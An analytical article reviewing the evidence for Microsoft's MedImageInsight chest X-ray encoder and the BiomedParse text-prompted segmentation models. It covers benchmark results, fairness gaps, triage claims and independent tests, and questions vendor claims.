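The best evidence for MedImageInsight on chest X-rays comes from 8,842 images at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each belongs to one of seven categories: a breathing tube, a feeding tube, a vascular line, a rib fracture, air around the lung, air in the abdomen, or a normal X-ray. The researchers put 64% of the images into a search database, used 16% to choose the number of neighbours and tested on the remaining 20%. MedImageInsight's mean AUC was 91.2 (out of 100), against 83.9 for RAD-DINO. It scored 96.7 at separating normal from abnormal X-rays, against RAD-DINO's 90.5.

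Codella and colleagues call this an "independent clinical evaluation", but three Wisconsin researchers, including Alan McMillan, are co-authors of the paper. The images appear to be new to the encoder, so the test counts as external validation of its embeddings. It isn't external validation of the complete classifier, because the search database came from the same hospital as the test images.

The abstract says that MedImageInsight "significantly outperformed" the other models on fairness across age and gender. The paper's text gives the gap between women and men as 0.3 points of mean AUC, but its appendix gives 92.5 for women and 90.4 for men, a gap of 2.1 points. The 0.3 matches the gap for distinguishing normal from abnormal. RAD-DINO's gap was slightly smaller, at 1.7 points, although it scored lower for both sexes. MedImageInsight's largest gap was for breathing tubes, with 91.1 for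 women and 84.9 for men.

Across five age groups, MedImageInsight's mean AUC was lowest for patients aged 20 to 40 (89.8) and highest for those under 20 (94.1). RAD-DINO's range was wider, from 79.2 to 86.1. These figures don't measure how often each group would get a false alarm at a shared cut-off. Most of the race differences in the independent test that included RAD-DINO were in those false-alarm rates.

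### The triage figure

The result Lungren publicised in March 2025, 99% sensitivity with 42% less work on normal X-rays, is for the same task of separating normal from abnormal. In the earlier example, 3 of the 297 X-rays the model cleared were abnormal, but the example assumed that 300 of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal.

McMillan's figures may come from the Wisconsin collection, in which only 13.4% of X-rays are normal. Of 1,000 X-rays with that mix, 866 would be abnormal and 134 normal. The model would correctly clear 56 normal X-rays and wrongly clear 9 abnormal ones, so about one in seven cleared X-rays would be abnormal. An ordinary department sees a higher proportion of normal X-rays, so a smaller share of those it cleared would be abnormal.

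It also matters which cases the model misses. Tubes and lines account for about 72% of the abnormal X-rays in the Wisconsin collection, and the staff who inserted them already know they are there. Only about 55 of the 866 would show a pneumothorax. The model could miss 8 of those 55, catch every other abnormal X-ray and still have a sensitivity of 99%. A hospital would need to know the sensitivity for each dangerous finding, which Lungren's post doesn't give.

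A saving of 42% is at least plausible. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, a different AI tool cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of normal chest X-rays at a sensitivity of 98% or more. But that tool's mistakes were on average more serious for patients than those of radiologists.

Performance also seems to depend heavily on how the model is set up. On LT-CXR, with text prompts instead of a local database, MedImageInsight's AUC for "No Finding" was 0.554, barely better than guessing. Differences in labelling may explain part of the low score. Still, a hospital can't assume the model will recognise normal X-rays without local examples.

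### The 2025 comparison with six rivals

Microsoft returned to the Wisconsin X-rays in November 2025, when its blog post *Medical imaging embeddings bake-off* (jamesonmerkow, 2025) compared MedImageInsight with six rivals and declared it the winner. Lungren didn't sign the post, but he co-authored the study behind it, *From Embeddings to Accuracy* (Li, Merkow and colleagues, 2025). Eight of the study's 14 authors gave a Microsoft affiliation.

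This time the researchers trained small classifiers on the embeddings. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no patient had images in both the training and test sets. The table compares the best scores with those from the 2024 search.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours, 2024 | Best classifier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | 91.2 | 93.1 |
| MedSigLIP (Google) | not tested | 91.0 |
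| RAD-DINO | 83.9 | 90.7 |
| CXR-Foundation (Google) | not tested | 88.6 |
| BiomedCLIP | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Med-Flamingo | 72.9 | 78.5 |

The sixth rival, DenseNet121, scored 81.1 with frozen embeddings and 87.2 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

MedImageInsight's lead over RAD-DINO shrank from 7.3 points to 2.4, probably because a trained classifier can ignore the parts of an embedding that encode irrelevant details, such as a patient's build, while nearest-neighbour search uses the whole embedding. RAD-DINO's embeddings seem to contain most of the same information about these findings, but in a form less suited to nearest-neighbour search. A hospital that plans to train a classifier therefore has less reason to prefer MedImageInsight for chest X-rays than the 2024 result suggested.

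The study can't establish the blog post's conclusion that training on many kinds of image produces more general embeddings than training on chest X-rays alone. MedImageInsight's image encoder is about four times the size of RAD-DINO's and also learned from text, and either difference could explain its lead. The study also tested the encoders only on chest X-rays.

Classifiers with high AUCs also performed poorly on some individual findings. The best classifier using MedImageInsight's embeddings had an AUC of 92.2 for pneumothorax but identified only 46.7% of the cases. It correctly labelled 19.1% of the X-rays in the breathing tube category and labelled 53.5% as showing feeding tubes. These errors are partly due to the test's format, which gave each X-ray a single correct label, though the same patient may well have both tubes. Li and colleagues also suggest that the encoder loses fine detail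 when it averages an image's features into one embedding.

The X-rays, which the post describes as "messy" clinical data, came from ordinary practice and from several manufacturers' equipment, but the researchers found them through keyword searches of reports and gave each a single label. A medical physicist and a radiologist assigned the labels by reviewing the reports, so the labels probably omit any finding that the original radiologist overlooked.

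### Premium claims and a warning about benchmarks

Microsoft claims that MedImageInsight Premium improves accuracy by 7–15% on standard benchmarks and that customers need up to 50% less labelled data for a new task. A footnote cites the 2024 paper for the benchmarks but attributes the premium results, which aren't in the paper, to an internal evaluation. Microsoft also doesn't explain what the percentages measure. If they were relative gains in AUC, a 7% improvement on the 0.937 for Mass General Brigham's chest X-rays would give 1.003, above the maximum possible AUC of 1. The gains must therefore come from tasks with lower scores or use another measure.

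Lungren and Codella co-authored *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a warning about benchmark scores. The study tested six large multimodal models, which answer questions about text and images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 67.6% when the researchers removed the images. They then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

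Such models can pick up clues from the wording of a question or recall an answer from their training data. These results don't apply to MedImageInsight, because an encoder that receives only an image can't use the wording of a question. The nearest equivalent for an encoder would be a test like RadEdit's with chest drains.

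## BiomedParse, outlining structures from a text prompt

BiomedParse takes an image and a short phrase, such as "liver tumor in abdominal CT", and marks the pixels that the phrase describes. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in the preprint *BiomedParse*, and *Nature Methods* published the final paper later that year. Lungren announced the version in Microsoft's catalog, MedImageParse, in October 2024 and MedImageParse 3D in his March 2025 post. He was not an author of the preprint, the final paper, or the 2025 paper behind the 3D model.

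### From a phrase to an outline

Two earlier tools, the general-purpose SAM and its medical adaptation MedSAM, usually need the user to draw a box around each object, and then they find the object's edges inside the box. Someone who can recognise the objects has to draw every box, which is slow on a tissue slide with hundreds of cells.

BiomedParse has an image encoder, a text encoder and a decoder that combines their outputs. The decoder gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the object named in the prompt, and pixels with a probability above a cut-off, normally 0.5, make up the outline.

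Zhao and colleagues trained the model on three tasks together: segmentation (outlining an object), detection (locating a named object) and recognition (labelling everything in the image). Each training example contains an image, a text and a reference outline, called a mask. Because the text doesn't give coordinates, the model can match the mask only by learning what the object looks like and where to find it. It therefore learns detection along with segmentation, and the user doesn't need to draw a box. During training, an extra classifier also predicts the object's broad type, such as heart or tumor, which encourages the image encoder to keep that information.

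For recognition, the software prompts the model with every known object type for that kind of scan and body part. It then drops the types that seem to be absent. Where the remaining types overlap, it assigns each pixel to the most probable one.

In a test on 42 colon tissue images, BiomedParse achieved a median Dice score of 0.942 using the single phrase "glandular structure in colon pathology image". MedSAM needed 430 tight boxes to do about as well. BiomedParse marks all matching pixels without separating individual objects, so counting cells takes additional software.

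### Six million triples from 45 datasets

The researchers combined 45 public datasets in which people had outlined objects, sometimes with help from software. These contained 1.1 million images and 3.4 million masks. CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional, so the researchers cut them into flat slices.

The datasets used different names for the same structures, so the researchers had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, propose a common list of object types. They then reviewed the list by hand and mapped it to a standard medical vocabulary. The preprint counts 82 types, while Microsoft's *Introducing BiomedParse, a groundbreaking foundation model for biomedical image analysis* counts 64. GPT-4 also wrote synonyms for the descriptions, which brought the total to 6.8 million triples, so Microsoft's advertised "over six million" counts each mask about twice, with different wording.

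This process could introduce errors when it gives one name to masks that follow different rules. For example, some datasets may include tumors in the outline of the liver while others leave them out. A model trained on both learns from contradictory examples, and its users can't be sure which outline to expect. Rokuss, Langenberg and colleagues (2025) had to resolve this kind of ambiguity for *VoxTell*, a rival model. Synonyms can also change the meaning, since "lesion" covers cysts as well as tumors. Zhao and colleagues describe a manual review of the object types but not of the synonyms.

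Some labels may themselves be too vague. The example prompts on Microsoft's catalog page for the 3D version, *MedImageParse3D*, include "prostate/uterus" as a single target.

### The comparison with box-based tools

The main test used 102,855 triples held out from the same 45 datasets. The researchers tested SAM and MedSAM both with perfect boxes, calculated from the reference masks with a 10-pixel margin, and with boxes from Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from text. BiomedParse had a higher Dice score than MedSAM even when MedSAM had perfect boxes, and its lead was larger when MedSAM used the detector's boxes.

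Perfect boxes favour the rival models because they show where the object is, and MedSAM may also have trained on some of the test images. But BiomedParse had trained on other images from every dataset in the test, while the researchers used the rival models without fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that text can replace boxes for the kinds of objects and datasets BiomedParse trained on, but it isn't external validation.

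The researchers also scored each task by its median Dice, which can stay high even when a model fails on many images. If a model outlined 60 of 100 tumors with a score of 0.9 and missed the other 40 completely, its median would be 0.9 but its mean would be 0.54.

BiomedParse had its largest advantage on irregular shapes. One measure of irregularity is how much of its tightest bounding box an object fills. A thin vessel that covers 200 pixels and runs diagonally across a 50-by-40-pixel box fills only a tenth of it, so the box gives little information about which pixels belong to the vessel. Across three measures of this kind, the average correlation between irregularity and BiomedParse's lead was 0.83. Its Dice score on irregular objects was 0.857, which the preprint describes as 39.6% higher than the best rival's. If that is a relative difference, the rival scored about 0.61.

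All 102,855 cases came with a mask, so the prompt always named something that was in the image. These Dice scores therefore can't measure how often the model outlines a tumor that isn't there.

### Prompts for things that aren't there

Zhao and colleagues added a separate check for such prompts. For each object type, they calculated the model's average pixel probability in every training image containing the object and fitted a curve to these averages. When the model outlines something in a new image, the software compares its average probability with the curve. This gives a p-value, the chance of a result this unusual if the object were present. The software does the same for the outlined area's red, green and blue values, then multiplies the four p-values and rejects the prompt if the product is below 0.01.

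This cut-off doesn't mean that the check wrongly rejects 1% of valid prompts, because it applies to the product of four p-values. Unremarkable values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, multiply to 0.006, which is low enough for a rejection. In the researchers' test, the check caught essentially all the invalid prompts, and 93% of the prompts it rejected were invalid. Its AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.61 for Grounding DINO's confidence score.

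But many of these prompts were probably easy to reject. The researchers paired images with object types that didn't belong in them, such as brain tissue in a chest X-ray. A radiologist is more likely to ask for a tumor on a scan that shows the right organ but no tumor.

In *R²-Seg*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on MRI scans with five types of tumor that BiomedParse hadn't learned. Half the slices showed a tumor. For four of the types, BiomedParse marked something on every tumor-free slice, often the whole organ. Shen and colleagues appear to have run the model without its rejection check, which would have been hard to apply anyway because it needs a curve fitted to training images of the same object.

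They also fine-tuned BiomedParse by training a small number of additional parameters in its decoder. The table compares the two versions.

| Tumor | Dice, original | Dice, fine-tuned | Tumor-free slices left blank, original | Tumor-free slices left blank, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.069 | 0.578 | 0% | 46% |
| Uterus | 0.190 | 0.514 | 0% | 39% |
| Prostate | 0.047 | 0.428 | 0% | 43% |
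| Breast | 0.144 | 0.611 | 3% | 52% |
| Cervix | 0.154 | 0.485 | 0% | 36% |

These Dice scores count a correctly blank slice as a perfect 1. On the slices that did show a bladder tumor, fine-tuning greatly improved the outlines, raising the score from what works out to about 0.14 to about 0.70. The fine-tuned model still falsely marked tumors on roughly half or more of the tumor-free slices, perhaps because Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it only on slices with tumors. It also became significantly worse at outlining normal organs on CT, especially the liver. A hospital might therefore need to keep the original model for organs and use the fine-tuned one only for tumors.

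Shen and colleagues' own method leaves BiomedParse unchanged. It locates the organ first, then discards any marked region that statistically resembles normal tissue. The method left 54% of the tumor-free bladder slices blank but flagged only 34% of the slices that showed a tumor.

### BoltzFormer and the 3D version

The original BiomedParse handles each slice of a CT or MRI scan separately. On a single slice, a small round spot in the lung could be a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on, and the neighbouring slices would usually show which it is. MedImageParse 3D takes the whole scan and returns a 3D mask. Microsoft says the model combines BiomedParse with BoltzFormer, a decoder designed for small objects.

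Zhao, Kiblawi and colleagues (2025) described BoltzFormer in *Boltzmann Attention Sampling for Image Analysis with Small Objects*. A standard decoder compares the prompt with features from the whole image, although a lung nodule may fill less than 0.1% of it. BoltzFormer samples a few promising places instead. It first gives every pixel a confidence, U, between 0 and 1. It calculates U from the pixel's features, much as the small classifier calculates a score from an embedding, but with new weights for each image and prompt. One model can therefore switch from kidneys to tumors without retraining. BoltzFormer then samples each pixel with a probability proportional to e^(U/τ), where τ is called the temperature.

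The decoder repeats the sampling in nine layers, updating the weights each time, while τ falls from 1 to 1/9. Suppose one pixel has a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.1. The decoder is about 2.2 times as likely to sample the first pixel in the first layer, and would be about 1,300 times as likely in the last layer if the confidences stayed the same. It therefore samples widely at first, which reduces the risk of missing a small object, and then concentrates on the pixels with the highest confidence.

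On seven public datasets, BoltzFormer's mean Dice score was 75.2 out of 100, against 73.0 for BiomedParse and 67.3 for nnU-Net, a standard method that the researchers trained separately for each of 35 targets. They had trained BoltzFormer specifically on these datasets, but hadn't fine-tuned BiomedParse on them. A fairer test used the same image encoder and training data with different decoders. For objects that filled less than 1% of the image, BoltzFormer scored 71.4 and SEEM, the design BiomedParse uses, scored 68.9. For larger objects, the scores were 87.5 and 87.1. The new decoder seems to help modestly with small objects. BoltzFormer missed the target completely in an estimated 1.4% of cases, typically when the object was only a few pixels across, had low contrast or had a lookalike nearby.

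All these tests used 2D slices, so they don't show how well the 3D version works. The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a successor called BiomedParse-V, which compresses information from neighbouring slices into a form that a 2D model can process. According to the review, BiomedParse-V outperformed supervised 3D models on several benchmarks. Microsoft's catalog page for MedImageParse 3D doesn't mention this method.

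The catalog is a poor guide to the architecture in general. On the page for the 2D version, *MedImageParse*, Microsoft credits the model with "extracting contextually relevant information from dense scientific texts", which seems to describe a language model. Microsoft repeats the phrase on the 3D page.

### New hospitals and new wording

Rokuss and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center tested several models on 11 datasets of 3D scans that VoxTell hadn't trained on. The original BiomedParse had a mean Dice score of 12.9 out of 100, the BoltzFormer version 30.6 and VoxTell 70.9. The BoltzFormer version did nearly as well as VoxTell on liver tumors (70.4 against 73.2) but scored only 2.0 on multiple sclerosis lesions and 1.4 on fractured bones, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on which targets it has learned. *Independent Benchmarking of Prompt-Based Medical Segmentation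 Models* reports that text-prompted models in general are similarly sensitive to training coverage.

The VoxTell team had an interest in the outcome, and its choice of prompts may have put BiomedParse at a disadvantage. The team gave every model the same standard terms, but BiomedParse was trained on phrases that also name the body part and type of scan.

A test at Mass General Brigham is harder to dismiss because the researchers had developed neither BiomedParse nor VoxTell. In *Exploring Prompt Alignment with Clinical Factors in Zero-Shot Segmentation VLMs for NSCLC*, Pai, Heintz and colleagues (2026) tested both models on CT scans from 93 lung cancer patients, using the best-performing prompt for each. BiomedParse had a mean Dice score of 0.252 and a median of 0.141. VoxTell's mean was 0.613, and an nnU-Net trained on the hospital's own data scored 0.690.

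BiomedParse scored 0.661 on the public lung tumor dataset in the BoltzFormer paper. Some of the drop at Mass General Brigham probably comes from scoring whole scans, where false alarms on tumor-free slices count against the model. But doctors planning radiotherapy have to work with whole scans, so the lower figure is more relevant.

BiomedParse did even worse with longer descriptions. Rokuss and colleagues used sentences from the radiology reports of 203 patients with lung tumors as prompts, such as "spiculated carcinoma in the left upper lobe with pleural contact". The BoltzFormer version scored 1.2 out of 100, and VoxTell scored 50.2. In *State-of-the-Art Text-Prompted Medical Segmentation Models…*, Baharoon, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested BiomedParse and four other models on findings from chest CT reports. The models did worst on abnormalities spread through the lung, and fine-tuning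 on free-text descriptions helped only a little. Fine-tuning helped much more in Shen and colleagues' test, where the model had to learn one new target at a time instead of interpreting varied sentences.

BiomedParse also did badly on tissue slides in *Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language* (2025), which introduced the rival model PathSegmentor. BiomedParse's Dice score was 0.242 and PathSegmentor's was 0.671. PathSegmentor had the advantage of training on the study's own collection, but it also scored higher on two datasets that BiomedParse had trained on.

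BiomedParse did better in some studies. In *DermaVQA-DAS* (2025), it beat MedSAM on skin photographs taken by patients. Its Dice score ranged from 0.53 to 0.61, depending mainly on how the researchers combined several people's reference outlines. Three different prompts gave almost the same results. In *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026), BiomedParse scored 0.973 on lungs and 0.897 on whole kidneys, but only 0.709 on kidney tumors and cysts.

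In the same study, giving BiomedParse's outlines to a model that answers questions about medical images raised its accuracy from 68.2% to 70.2%, while deliberately wrong outlines lowered it to 64.2%. In the 249 cases where BiomedParse's outline had a Dice score below 0.7, using that outline reduced accuracy from 65.1% to 60.2%. Software that relies on BiomedParse therefore needs some way to detect bad outlines, or it may do worse than it would with no outline.
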